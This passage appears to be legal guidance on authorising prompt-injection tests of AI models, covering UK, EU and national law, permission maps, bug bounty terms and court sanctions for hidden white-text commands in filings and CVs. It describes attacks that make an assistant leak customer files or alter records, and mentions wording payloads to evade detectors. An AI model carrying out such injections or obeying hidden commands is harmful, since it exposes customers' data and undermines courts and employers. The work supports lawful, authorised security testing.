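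Two High Court judges reversed the ruling on 11 May 2006. Mr Justice Jack agreed that the owner of a computer that can receive email ordinarily consents to people sending it. He compared the owner to a householder, who consents to members of the public walking up the path to the door, but not to a burglar doing so or to somebody choking the letter box with rubbish. The company's implied consent did not cover emails sent to interrupt the proper operation of its system rather than to communicate with the company.

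Jack J illustrated the point with an imaginary phone call. If Lennon had called Rhodes to ask whether he could email her about his dismissal, she would have wondered why he bothered to ask. If he had asked to send half a million emails, he would have got "a quite different answer". The judge considered the emails together because Lennon had a single purpose from the start and set them all off with a single action. The forged sender also counted against Lennon, although the judge left open whether a false name would make every email unauthorised, giving the example of a joke.

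Lord Justice Keene agreed, but made a slightly different distinction, between bulk email that overwhelms a server and email that the recipient doesn't want but that does not harm the server. An owner who fails to block the second kind may have consented to it.

The court sent the case back to the district judge, who still had to decide whether Lennon knew that his emails were unauthorised. Lennon then pleaded guilty, so the judge never decided that question. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that he received a curfew.

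### Applying the case to a single email

Jack J's imaginary phone call works well for an insurance claim with instructions hidden in it. If the tester had phoned the insurer and asked to send an email designed to make its assistant send out another customer's file, the insurer would have refused, or at least asked to speak to the tester's lawyer. Jack J suggested that the same test could help decide whether Lennon knew his emails were unauthorised, and a tester who chose not to ask would struggle to say they expected the insurer to agree.

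Because injection works only some of the time, a tester may email the same payload thirty times under invented names. A court following Lennon would probably judge the thirty emails as a whole, as one course of conduct whose purpose existed from the first message.

The comparison with Lennon is weaker on harm. His emails brought the server down, whereas an injected claim takes up no more room than a genuine one and leaves the mail system working normally. A defence lawyer would quote Keene LJ and call the claim merely unwanted mail that the insurer could have filtered. The prosecution would reply with Keene LJ's phrase "or otherwise harm", but he was speaking of harm to the server, and the injected email does its harm in other software.

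Lennon also had no wish to communicate with anybody, whereas a claim containing an injected instruction may still give a plausible account of a flooded kitchen. If the instruction is only to include a harmless string in the reply, it is hard to say that it interrupts the system's proper operation. It is also harder to predict what the insurer would say if the tester phoned to ask first, since some companies welcome that kind of check.

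Parliament has since replaced section 3 with the present version, in force from 2007 in Scotland and 2008 elsewhere in the UK. It now refers to an unauthorised "act" instead of a modification, but authorisation still depends on consent from someone entitled to give it, so the reasoning on implied consent should carry over. The judges deliberately did not define the limits of that consent. Their decision is good authority that people with an open inbox do not consent to everything sent to it, but much weaker authority on whether a single manipulative email falls outside their consent.

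### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* (2013) sets minimum rules on computer crime for every member state except Denmark. Each country turns these rules into national law, which can be stricter, and its courts try people under that law.

Article 3 requires countries to punish intentional access without right to all or part of an information system when it is committed "by infringing a security measure". Articles 4 and 5 do not require a breach of a security measure. Article 4, on illegal system interference, covers seriously hindering or interrupting a system's functioning, intentionally and without right, by means that include inputting, transmitting or altering data. Article 5, on illegal data interference, covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data. Countries may exclude minor cases from all three offences.

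Suppose a tester's account lets them add files to the insurer's shared document store, and one of those files contains a payload. The article that applies depends on what the payload makes the assistant do.

Data interference is the most natural fit if the assistant changes a policyholder's address. It probably matters little that the tester never touched the address directly, because the article covers altering data, not entering a system. Data interference could also apply earlier, if the tester hides the payload by editing a colleague's document instead of uploading a new one.

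The offence of system interference requires a serious effect. A skewed summary of one claim is probably not serious enough. A document that makes the assistant reject every claim for a day might qualify, because the tester has input data that stopped the claims service from working properly.

The leak is harder to classify as an offence. The neighbour's record is intact and the system is running normally, which leaves illegal access, but the tester uploaded the file through an account they were entitled to use. A prosecutor would say that the customer database has access controls and that the payload got round them by using the assistant's credentials. The defence would reply that the controls worked as the insurer had set them, so the tester infringed none of them. The prosecution would have a better case if the insurer had installed a detector for injected instructions and the tester had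 worded the payload to evade it.

So the directive has much the same gap as the American statute, but national law may fill it. France punishes fraudulent access even if no security measure is breached, while Germany's access offence requires overcoming protection against unauthorised access. Using the same file in a test could therefore be a clear offence in France but a debatable one in Germany.

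The directive is more favourable to hired testers. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, state that it imposes no criminal liability for acts committed without criminal intent, such as when a company has assigned someone to test its security. They also state that there should be no criminal liability where a breach of terms of service is the only thing that makes access unauthorised. Recitals guide courts but are not rules, so a testing firm should still check national law for an equivalent. Whether conduct is "without right" depends on permission from the owner or another right holder "of the system or of part of it", so there is reason to check who holds rights in each part.

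### Protection for researchers without permission

A firm that stays within the insurer's written permission has little need for a legal defence for researchers. That defence matters to someone who tests without permission, and perhaps to a hired tester whose email is passed on to a loss adjuster's assistant. Under the directive, member states should try to provide legal ways to find and report security gaps, but it does not specify how, and national solutions differ.

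Belgium introduced an exemption for security researchers in 2023 and revised it in a 2024 law implementing NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important networks. The researcher must act without intent to defraud or harm, and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw. They must send a short notification to the organisation responsible and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of discovery, and a full one within 72 hours. They need the centre's agreement to publish. Testing some public bodies, including the intelligence services, requires a written agreement in advance.

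The Belgian deadline does not suit injection testing very well, because measuring a success rate takes many trials. A cautious researcher would count the deadline from the first successful injection.

Portugal amended its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), which reports on a campaign for similar reform in Britain, the amended law allows some work without explicit permission and some unforeseen technical overreach if the purpose is legitimate. That might help the tester whose payload reached the loss adjuster. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not take harmful actions such as flooding a server or installing malware. They must respect the integrity of any data they find and delete it within 10 days after the problem is fixed.

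The decree also rules out social engineering and phishing, which the most effective payloads closely resemble. Social engineering usually means deceiving a person, and here the tester deceives a program. But the email arrives in a claims handler's inbox under an invented name, so a court could decide that the handler was deceived too.

In both countries, an outsider whose payload produces only a harmless string, and who promptly reports the flaw, has a reasonable argument for protection. Extracting real customer files to make the report more impressive would weaken that argument.

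German law is less safe to rely on. In November 2024 the justice ministry published a draft under which a researcher's access would not be unauthorised if they acted to find a vulnerability, intended to inform someone able to fix it, and did only what was necessary. The governing coalition collapsed that month, and parliament did not pass the draft before the February 2025 election. Computer Weekly reports that the campaign's 2026 list nevertheless includes Germany among countries that have secured protection. The list mixes different kinds of protection, since it also includes the United States, where the Justice Department's charging policy is not a statutory defence. A tester in Germany should find an enacted provision and the date it takes effect before treating the draft's conditions as law.

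Britain has been promising reform for some time but has not settled what it will be. In December 2025, Computer Weekly reported, a minister spoke of a "statutory defence" that would let researchers spot and share vulnerabilities if they met certain safeguards. In February 2026, MPs in committee debated proposals to review the Act, including an opposition proposal to review whether researchers needed a defence to the access offence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

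The King's Speech in May then placed reform in a National Security Bill. The government's notes, quoted in the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported that legislation was expected later in the year, but that ministers had published no draft and might focus on investigative powers instead.

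Those notes may have raised hopes too high. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had expected and covered only scanning for known vulnerabilities. She also objected to tying protection to professional roles or certifications, since many researchers work independently. A defence limited to such scanning would not protect someone who sends a new payload to a stranger's assistant. CyberUp wants courts to weigh the benefit of the work against its harm and to consider the researcher's proportionality, intent and competence. That approach could cover a careful injection test.

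The National Security (State Threats) Bill, introduced on 9 June, is separate from this reform despite its similar name, and it does not create a new hacking defence. It gives the Home Secretary powers over bodies involved in foreign threats, according to Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026). Until Parliament amends the 1990 Act itself, an uninvited tester in Britain has no statutory defence based on good-faith research.

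### When the parties are in different countries

If the insurer is in London, the testing firm in Lisbon, the customer database in Dublin and the model provider in the United States, one email could fall under the criminal law of all four countries.

British jurisdiction depends on what UK legislation calls a "significant link". For the access offence, this link exists if the accused was in the relevant part of the UK when they acted, or if the computer holding the target data was there. For the section 3 offence, it exists if the accused or the affected computer was there. For a British national acting abroad, there is also a link if the act was an offence in the country where it took place.

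The insurer's London address is not on that list. If the Lisbon tester is Portuguese and every relevant machine is in Dublin, British prosecutors may struggle to show a link, though a mail server or a claims handler's laptop in London could provide one. Irish law would apply to the Dublin database in any case. EU countries also have jurisdiction over offences that people commit from their territory, so the tester has to comply with Portuguese law. The American statute can apply to computers abroad if their use affects American commerce.

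Before the test, the firm should therefore:

1. Ask the insurer where each system runs, including the mail server, document store, customer database, backups and model. A cloud contract may keep stored records in Ireland while sending each request to a model elsewhere.
2. Get written permission that identifies those systems, from people entitled to give it, before anyone sends a payload.
3. Have a lawyer check the offences in each country where a tester, a machine or an affected customer is located, and ask about the testers' nationalities.
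4. Follow the strictest applicable rule on data and reporting, and settle conflicts in advance. A duty to delete data within 10 days of a fix, for example, may clash with a contract that keeps test logs for a year.

A legal exemption for researchers applies only in the country that grants it. Portuguese law can protect the Lisbon tester from prosecution in Portugal, but it does not bind a prosecutor in Dublin or London. The insurer can remove much of the difficulty by giving the firm a copy of the assistant that runs in one country, holds only fake records and cannot reach anyone else's systems.

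## Finding out whose permission is needed

An insurer can authorise tests only on systems it controls, but an emailed payload may pass through systems belonging to half a dozen companies. The testing firm therefore has to work out the payload's route before it asks anyone to sign an authorisation.

### Tracing the payload

1. Write down where the payload will first sit and whose account will put it there.
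2. Follow every copy. The mail server stores one, the spam filter may send another to an outside vendor, an archive may keep a third, and forwarding rules can make more.
3. List every AI system that may read a copy, including those nobody means to test. If the finance department has a search tool that summarises the shared document store, it belongs on the list.
4. For each AI system, list the tools it can use, the systems those tools reach and the places its output goes. Stop only at a system that stores or displays text and passes it to no other software.
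5. Next to each point, name the organisation that controls it and the person there who is entitled to give permission.
6. Ask what that person can permit: putting the material there, steering the software that reads it, or causing effects such as a look-up or an outgoing message.

The firm can check the first four steps by sending an ordinary claim that contains a unique reference number and no instruction. The insurer's staff then search their logs, archives and outgoing mail for the number. If it turns up somewhere unexpected, the diagrams left out a branch. The search covers only systems the insurer can access, so the firm should also ask each outside vendor where it sends the data it receives.

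Step 5 often takes the longest. The claims director who hires the firm may run the assistant, while the IT department runs the document store and a sister company owns the customer database. The director's signature doesn't cover the other two unless they have authorised the director to sign for them, and the firm should ask to see that authorisation in writing.

### What the insurer cannot sign for

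The insurer wrote the assistant's standing instructions, chose its tools and can switch it off. The insurer could change those instructions to make the assistant email a fake record to a tester. A payload produces the same result indirectly, so the insurer can permit a tester to steer the assistant this way. This reasoning applies only to what the insurer itself controls.

If an insurer's AI assistant reads a public forum for repair costs, the insurer may want to know whether a forum post could steer it. But the forum belongs to another company, and other people's software reads it too. The insurer therefore needs the forum owner's permission to put a hostile post there, even though it can decide for itself to let its assistant read one.

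The model provider has a contract with the insurer, and a test request goes through the insurer's account like any other. The provider may see only that a customer has started sending text that looks like an attack. If it suspends the account, the assistant stops working for genuine claims too. The insurer cannot waive the provider's terms by signing a letter to a testing firm, and the firm may not know those terms unless it asks for the contract.

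A cloud host's customers share its buildings and networks, and often its physical machines. An injected email is unlikely to affect any of them. But if the payload makes the assistant run code, or the firm sends thousands of trials in an hour, the effects could reach equipment that the insurer only rents.

Customers don't control any of the systems on the route, but their records may be on it. Even if privacy law lets the insurer use real records in a test, the insurer would be relying on its own legal grounds, not on customers' consent. If a customer's file leaked, the insurer could not tell them that they had agreed to its use.

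### Permission by channel

The same payload can require one signature or five, depending on where the tester puts it.

| Channel | Who must agree | Who else may read the payload | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test mailbox | The operator, and the mail host if its terms restrict such messages | Spam filters, archives, staff who receive forwarded mail | A mailbox on a separate server that accepts mail only from the tester |
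| Shared document store | The operator, the owner of the folder, and any other company that shares the store | Colleagues, their assistants, search indexes | A separate store with the same structure and invented documents |
| Calendar invitation | The operator and the holder of each calendar invited | Other guests, their assistants, phones that copy the calendar | Test accounts with no outside guests |
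| Public web page | The site's owner and its host, as well as the assistant's operator | Search engines, archives, any AI agent that visits | A page on a private server that only the assistant can reach |
| Third-party code repository | The repository's owner, the platform that hosts it, and the operator of the coding assistant under test | Contributors, their coding assistants, automatic build systems | A private copy that the operator owns, with automatic builds switched off |
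| Connected outside tool | The company that runs the tool, and the operator | The tool's own AI features, its support staff, possibly its other customers | A mock tool that returns prepared answers |

Asking crawlers to stay away does not make a public page private, because they can ignore the request. The tester also cannot rely on taking the page down, because a search engine or an archive may already have copied it.

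Every substitute has limits. A test on a private server can show whether the assistant obeys a hostile page once it reads one, but not whether its ordinary web search would have found the page. The firm can often test the search separately with a harmless public page that contains a unique string and no instruction.

### Reading the terms of cloud hosts and model providers

Permission under a cloud host's testing policy does not give permission under a model provider's usage policy, because the two cover different things. The host is mainly protecting its machines and its other customers, so its policy is the place to look for rules on scanning, traffic and attempts to break out of a rented machine. The provider also has to protect its model from misuse, so its policy is the place to look for rules on adversarial prompts, harmful content and attempts to extract the provider's own instructions.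 Some cloud companies also sell access to models, and an insurer that buys both from one company may have accepted both sets of terms through a single account.

Each company writes and revises its own terms, so the version in force on the dates of the test applies. The firm should keep a dated copy of that version and sort every planned act into one of three groups.

- **Allowed without notice.** The policy names the act, or a category that plainly includes it, and attaches no condition that the test would break. General encouragement to test one's own application is weaker evidence, because it may cover the application's code but not hostile requests to the model behind it.
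- **Needs approval.** The company asks for notice or a form, or the policy is silent or ambiguous. The request should describe the act specifically. "Security testing of our AI assistant" could get a yes from someone who was thinking of a network scan.
- **Banned.** The insurer's agreement makes no difference here. The firm has to drop the act, obtain a written exception or find a substitute, such as running the same tools with a model on the insurer's own machines. Results from a different model will not show how often the original would have obeyed.

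For the claims assistant, the firm should check whether the terms allow acts such as sending injected instructions through the insurer's account, repeating them many times, trying to extract the insurer's standing instructions, and having the assistant call tools that run in the cloud. The firm should also check the terms of any model it uses to write payloads. That model may come from a different provider, which has no contract with the insurer and will see only a customer asking for help with an attack.

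### Permission to submit a document

The argument that the insurer's open inbox amounts to consent closely resembles one that could be made in litigation, where parties have a right to file documents and some parties have hidden instructions in their filings.

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers about R$84,000 (roughly $16,500). Their client, who operated tractors and other farm machines, was suing his employer for overtime and other payments. The lawyers' petition contained a line of white text on a white background instructing any AI that read it to contest the petition superficially and not challenge the documents. Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps Brazil's labour judges draft decisions, raised an alert and blocked the text, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*.

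The attempt had no effect, because Galileu did not follow the command and the employer never filed a defence that it could have weakened. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a commentary by Sagin, who heads a state bar association's AI committee, quotes the judge as holding that the wrong was complete once the document containing the command was filed, whatever the result. The lack of harm did reduce the fine, which was 10% of the sum claimed, half the legal maximum. Brazilian procedure normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar, but the judge fined these lawyers directly, reasoning that drafting a petition is the lawyer's responsibility and that sabotaging the court's systems is no part of representing a client.

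The lawyers denied bad faith. They said they were trying to protect their client from AI, and had aimed the line at the defence that opposing lawyers would write, not at the judge (their joint statement is in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*). The wording partly supports this, since defendants contest petitions. But the employer had not agreed to take instructions from them either. The state bar suspended both for 30 days. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reported that one of them said she had not had access to the case file before the ruling. In October, Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reported that they hoped to have the fine reversed.

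An American judge cited the Brazilian ruling on 6 August 2026, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the American decision as apparently the first in the US to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a healthcare company in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In a July motion, he hid tiny white text telling any AI to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling by the clerk as a mistake. Judge Walter Spader noticed that the document had more white space than Elliott's other filings.

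The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings, so this attempt failed too. Judge Spader held that the failure did not excuse the attempt. He took away Elliott's right to file electronically but let the case continue on paper. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* includes Elliott's objection that paper filing would not prevent prompt injection, because court staff may scan a printed page with faint text on it.

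The judge's reasoning bears on what an invitation to submit covers. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge's view that a filing rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Elliott had sent a second message that his opponent could neither see nor answer. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the judge compared this to communicating with the court without the other side's knowledge.

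Neither decision binds a court that hears an insurer's complaint, and both rest on duties of good faith that people owe to courts. Judge Spader also gave great weight to concealment, and said that Elliott had been free to address the court's AI in plain, visible words. His reasoning fits the water-damage claim email less well if the payload is in ordinary black type and worded like a note on claims handling. Still, both judges treated the right to file as a right to address the reader, and neither thought it let the filer give orders to the reader's software. An insurer could likewise argue that inviting people to email claims does not let them give orders to its software.

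Other Brazilian courts have punished similar conduct. TRT-5, another regional labour court, imposed a fine over a white-on-white command at the end of an appeal and ordered disciplinary and criminal inquiries. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that in September two Supreme Court justices voted to fine a lawyer who admitted the tactic and said "anguish" had driven him to it. On 30 September, one of the court's justices, Alexandre de Moraes, fined a different lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden line about refusing GPT's commands. Folha Popular's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* reports that this lawyer said he had only filed a document a colleague had drafted. That excuse did not spare him the fine, and a tester who sends a colleague's payload without reading it should not expect it to work either.

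### Hidden instructions in CVs and papers

Job applicants use the same method on the software that employers use to screen CVs. This still seems to be fairly rare, although Alston & Bird describes it as routine. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real CVs in which about 1% contained hidden injections. More than 90% of those injections were false data, such as invented skills or jobs, so fewer than 200 CVs, or about one in a thousand, contained instructions to the software.

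An employer who asks for a CV invites candidates to make statements about themselves. If a candidate hides a list of invented qualifications in the CV, the employer can deal with it as it would any other lie. But a candidate who hides an instruction to rank them first is trying to take over the employer's judgement, which the employer did not invite. Bush and Gray add that a manipulated screening tool could expose the employer to discrimination claims, so other applicants may bear some of the harm.

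Researchers have done much the same with papers under peer review. Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, cites a July 2025 Nikkei report on authors who hid prompts asking for only positive reviews. An author has no permission to influence the review this way, even if they defend the prompt as a trap for reviewers who paste manuscripts into a chatbot. Those reviewers may well be breaking the journal's rules, but that is a matter for the journal to raise with them.

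The journal could set such a trap itself, since it runs the review process. It could add a harmless instruction to the manuscripts to include a particular odd phrase in the review. If the phrase appeared, it would suggest that the reviewer had used a model, and the instruction wouldn't favour any paper.

### "I was only testing"

In his defence, Elliott told the court that he had acted as a dutiful citizen auditing its AI systems. He said some of his motions had come back with only the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them. In an email to 404 Media, he argued that the text could do no harm because nobody would find it if the court used no AI, and if the court did use AI, it would confirm that an AI had processed the document.

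His payload was badly designed for that purpose. It asked the AI to side with him, whereas a neutral check would have asked for a harmless string. He also could not see what a court's AI produced, so the only result he could have observed was a ruling in his favour, which would have looked the same if the judge had agreed with him. After the judge warned him about hidden text, he hid more in later filings and said it was a joke. The judge did not find his account credible.

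An outsider would be much easier to believe if they had written down the plan beforehand, asked the insurer's assistant only for a harmless string and reported the result the same day. That might reduce a penalty, but it would not show that the insurer had agreed to the test.

Brazilian legal guidance leaves little room for the defence that a hidden command in a court filing was only a test. Sagin writes that such commands breach the duty of good faith even when they are "experimental". A technical note by CIJMG (2026), a unit of the Minas Gerais state courts, treats prompt injection as inherently wilful and as a form of procedural fraud. That definition is too broad for testing in general, because an authorised tester also inserts the command on purpose. The criminal offence is narrower, as Sagin explains that procedural fraud requires an aim of misleading a judge or an expert, and that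 lawyers disagree about whether it covers hidden commands at all. Someone who only tried to make the AI system output a harmless string could deny having that aim.

The courts want their systems tested. On 9 June 2026, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026) sent them a technical note proposing measures to prevent, detect and audit hidden commands. In an earlier note, which Sagin summarises, the state court in Rondônia called for vulnerability tests before a court approves an AI system. A specialist hired by a court to run such tests could put a white-on-white command in a test petition without doing anything wrong. Anyone who claims to have been testing should therefore be able to name the person who authorised the test and produce the authorisation letter.

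### The insurer's permission map

Suppose the firm has traced the route and wants to test all three of the assistant's channels. The table shows whose permission it needs at each point.

| Point on the route | Who controls it | What they can permit | If permission is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's mail account | The firm and its mail company | Sending the payload | Send from a server the firm runs |
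| Claims inbox | The insurer's IT department | Receiving payloads from named addresses | Use a separate test mailbox |
| Spam filter | The outside vendor | Processing payloads in its own systems | Route test mail around the filter |
| Document store | The insurer's IT department and the folder's owner | Uploading marked test files | Use a separate store |
| Web page | The site's owner and host | Publishing the payload | Serve the page from a private server |
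| Claims assistant | The executive responsible for it | Steering it, and using its tools | Do not test |
| Model | The model provider | Adversarial requests through the insurer's account | Hold back those payloads, or use another model |
| Cloud machines | The cloud host, within the insurer's contract | The planned type and volume of testing | Reduce the test to what the policy allows |
| Customer database | The sister company that owns it | Look-ups of fake records | Connect a copy with only fake records |
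| Real customers' data | The insurer holds it, but it concerns the customers | The insurer can permit access, not consent for customers | Keep real records out of reach |
| Outgoing email | The insurer, and whoever receives it | Messages to the firm's own mailbox | Divert all messages to a holding folder |
| Loss adjuster's assistant | The loss adjuster | Receiving payloads, and steering its own assistant | Switch off forwarding |

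The firm should ask the outside companies first, because their answers may change what it needs from the insurer. If the model provider refuses repeated trials, for example, the firm has no reason to ask the IT department to keep a test mailbox open for a month.

If testers have neither permission for a point on the route nor a workable substitute for it, they can't send any payload that could reach it, but the rest of the test can go ahead. With forwarding switched off, the firm can send its water-damage claim without the loss adjuster's agreement. If somebody switches forwarding back on or connects a new tool to the assistant, the route changes, and the firm has to trace it again before sending the next payload.

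## Testing under a published programme or safe harbour

A company can authorise testing through a published policy as well as by signed letter. If the policy sets out which systems outsiders may test and how, anyone who keeps to its conditions has the company's authorisation. Neither the CFAA nor the British Computer Misuse Act requires the owner to name the person it permits. The best-known form is the bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to report flaws and pays for reports that meet its terms. Other companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is similar but usually offers no payment.

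For the claims assistant, the testing policy has to come from the insurer. A policyholder who works in security might suspect that an emailed claim could steer the assistant. The model provider's bounty wouldn't cover this, because it applies to the provider's own products and not to what customers build with them. Microsoft's 2026 bounty for its office assistant, for example, excluded flaws in agents that users had created with an insecure design. If the insurer has published no testing policy, the policyholder can only ask for permission or experiment on an assistant of their own.

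### Authorised, accepted and paid for

"Out of scope" in a bounty policy may mean that the company forbids an act, that it doesn't want reports about it, or only that it won't pay for them. Companies often mix these kinds of exclusion in one list or spread them over several web pages.

Microsoft encourages some security testing that it usually doesn't pay for. Its Security Testing Rules of Engagement encourage people to try to break out of the boundaries of its AI systems, including by "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt", as long as they work in their own accounts or have explicit permission. Yet under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker typically earns nothing. A researcher who gets Copilot to ignore its instructions in a test account therefore probably won't be paid, but they can still report it, since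 Microsoft offers to review every submission. They may get a public acknowledgement if the report leads to a fix.

It is less clear whether researchers may extract the system prompt. Microsoft also lists attempts to leak it among the findings that typically earn nothing, which does not in itself prohibit them. But the Rules of Engagement prohibit extracting configuration files and "any other unauthorized data", and Microsoft could argue that a hidden system prompt is one or the other. A researcher who wants to try should ask Microsoft first.

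Testing for a type of finding that a company excludes from reward may still be lawful, but the exclusion alone doesn't determine whether it is. If the company authorises the test elsewhere in its policy, that permission applies even without a reward. But if the company bans the test, as Microsoft bans tests that try to overload a service, a serious finding does not make the test permissible afterwards.

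The hardest case is a policy that excludes a finding but doesn't mention the testing that produces it. The researcher then has only the terms of service and the general law to go by. Someone who types a jailbreak into their own account may only have broken a contract. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, explain that a breach of contract can lead to a lawsuit for money or a court order, but not to prison or a criminal record. The company can also close the account. Someone who emails a payload to another organisation's assistant is in a worse position, because in Britain they may have committed the unauthorised access offence as soon as the mail server handles the message.

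### What five companies ask for

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for AI risks that may not count as conventional security flaws. GitLab (2026), which makes tools for software developers, had revised its rules on prompt injection two months earlier. Google launched a programme for AI flaws in October 2025, and OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives some of the programme's examples. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explained why it had left jailbreaks out of an earlier scheme. By May 2026 Anthropic had closed its old disclosure programme and was sending researchers to its public bounty. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards whatever the question.

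| Programme | Findings it may reward | Usual exclusions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time, causing harm or a leak | Jailbreaks; content-rule bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Tests of connected tools must follow third parties' terms |
| GitLab | Injection as a first step to harm beyond its security boundary | Injection on its own | A local copy for most tests; identifiable accounts on the live site |
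| Microsoft Copilot | Injection with a security impact on another user | Injection that affects only the attacker; system-prompt leaks | A personal test account; no use of a flaw beyond the first proof |
| Google | Indirect injection that triggers a rogue action or sends out private data | Jailbreaks, under the 2024 rules | Notice to Google before publication |
| Anthropic | Reproducible security flaws; universal jailbreaks in the separate scheme | Reports too thin to reproduce | Accounts registered with a HackerOne email address |

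Most of these companies want a report to show an effect on someone other than the tester. Google's examples include an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its flagship products, and up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data. Under GitLab's rule, a planted comment that makes a coding assistant write nonsense would probably earn nothing, but one that makes it disclose private code to a stranger might qualify.

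These reward terms encourage researchers to show harm, but the rules of conduct limit how much harm they may cause. Microsoft forbids any use of a flaw beyond an initial proof of concept. A researcher who comes across someone else's data must stop at once, notify Microsoft and delete the data. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, allows only acts "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists.

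A researcher can satisfy both by playing the attacker and the victim. They open two test accounts, put a marker in one and try to extract it using the other. Microsoft encourages test accounts and asks researchers to include "MSOBB" in the name where possible so that its staff can recognise them. GitLab and Anthropic ask for an email address tied to the researcher's HackerOne profile. OpenAI's announcement contains no rule about who must own the victim's account, but a researcher who owns both accounts avoids exposing anyone else's data.

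OpenAI's 50% rule sets how reliably an attack must work to qualify for its programme. The threshold is a poor measure of danger, because a payload that works three times in ten doesn't qualify, yet an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one success. Researchers also have to repeat an attack to show that it meets the threshold. Repeating an attack on a Microsoft product could break Microsoft's rule against using a flaw beyond the first proof, so anyone who plans to measure a success rate there should get agreement to the number of runs.

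OpenAI also requires tests of MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, to comply with any third party's terms. If a researcher connects an OpenAI agent to another company's calendar service and plants a payload in an invitation, they need to check the calendar company's rules too.

Some permissions and rewards last only a short time. The Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only participants in a particular hacking event could earn money from it. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, let the company change its terms at any time, and anyone who continues to take part accepts the new ones. GitLab gave researchers a seven-day grace period when it narrowed its rules on denial-of-service reports, but that period did not cover prompt injection.

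Large headline rewards can mislead too. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a higher top payout in OpenAI's separate Security Bug Bounty, but only for exceptional critical vulnerabilities. OpenAI may move a report between the two programmes, so a researcher who submits an injection finding cannot be sure which pay scale will apply.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

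On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, announced a standard promise that its customers can adopt for research on their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). The company profits from more testing, but the text is public, so researchers can judge it for themselves.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct, in good faith, "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Researchers must design the work to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and must use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users.

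An organisation that adopts the statement treats this research as authorised and makes three promises:

- It exempts the research, on a limited basis, from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue the researcher or report them, even for bypassing technical measures that protect the AI system in scope.
- If someone else takes legal action, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, provided that the researcher asks and it has the information.

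HackerOne gives four examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition: withholding findings until somebody pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, extracting sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product. A researcher who makes the claims assistant email out a real customer's file could therefore lose the protection.

HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, introduced in 2022 for ordinary software, covers access to a computer "solely" for good-faith work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". The later AI statement drops "solely" and covers unintended outcomes as well. The broader wording helps a researcher whose payload makes the claims assistant describe a doubtful claim as sound, since the insurer might deny that a bad summary is a security flaw. It also helps people who study bias or dangerous answers.

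In other respects the AI statement is narrower. The older text covers research that benefits the whole class of systems to which the tested computer belongs, whereas the AI text mentions only the tested system and its users, which may exclude a policyholder whose record leaks. Both texts waive terms of service that conflict with good-faith research, but the AI text adds the words "on a limited basis". The older text also requires a good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines, while the AI text covers research that the researcher has "reported to us while this program is active". Read literally, those words exclude a test that found nothing and went unreported. HackerOne probably did not intend this, because it argues in its guidance that protection should not depend on terms people accept when they submit a report. A careful researcher would still report a test that found nothing.

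The definition may not cover indirect injection. Defence lawyers would argue under the CFAA that someone who emails the public claims address never accesses or uses the assistant. It would be odd if an argument that helps against the criminal charge also deprived the researcher of the safe harbour, and an adopter would look foolish relying on it. The insurer can avoid the question by stating that outsiders may send test instructions to a named mailbox.

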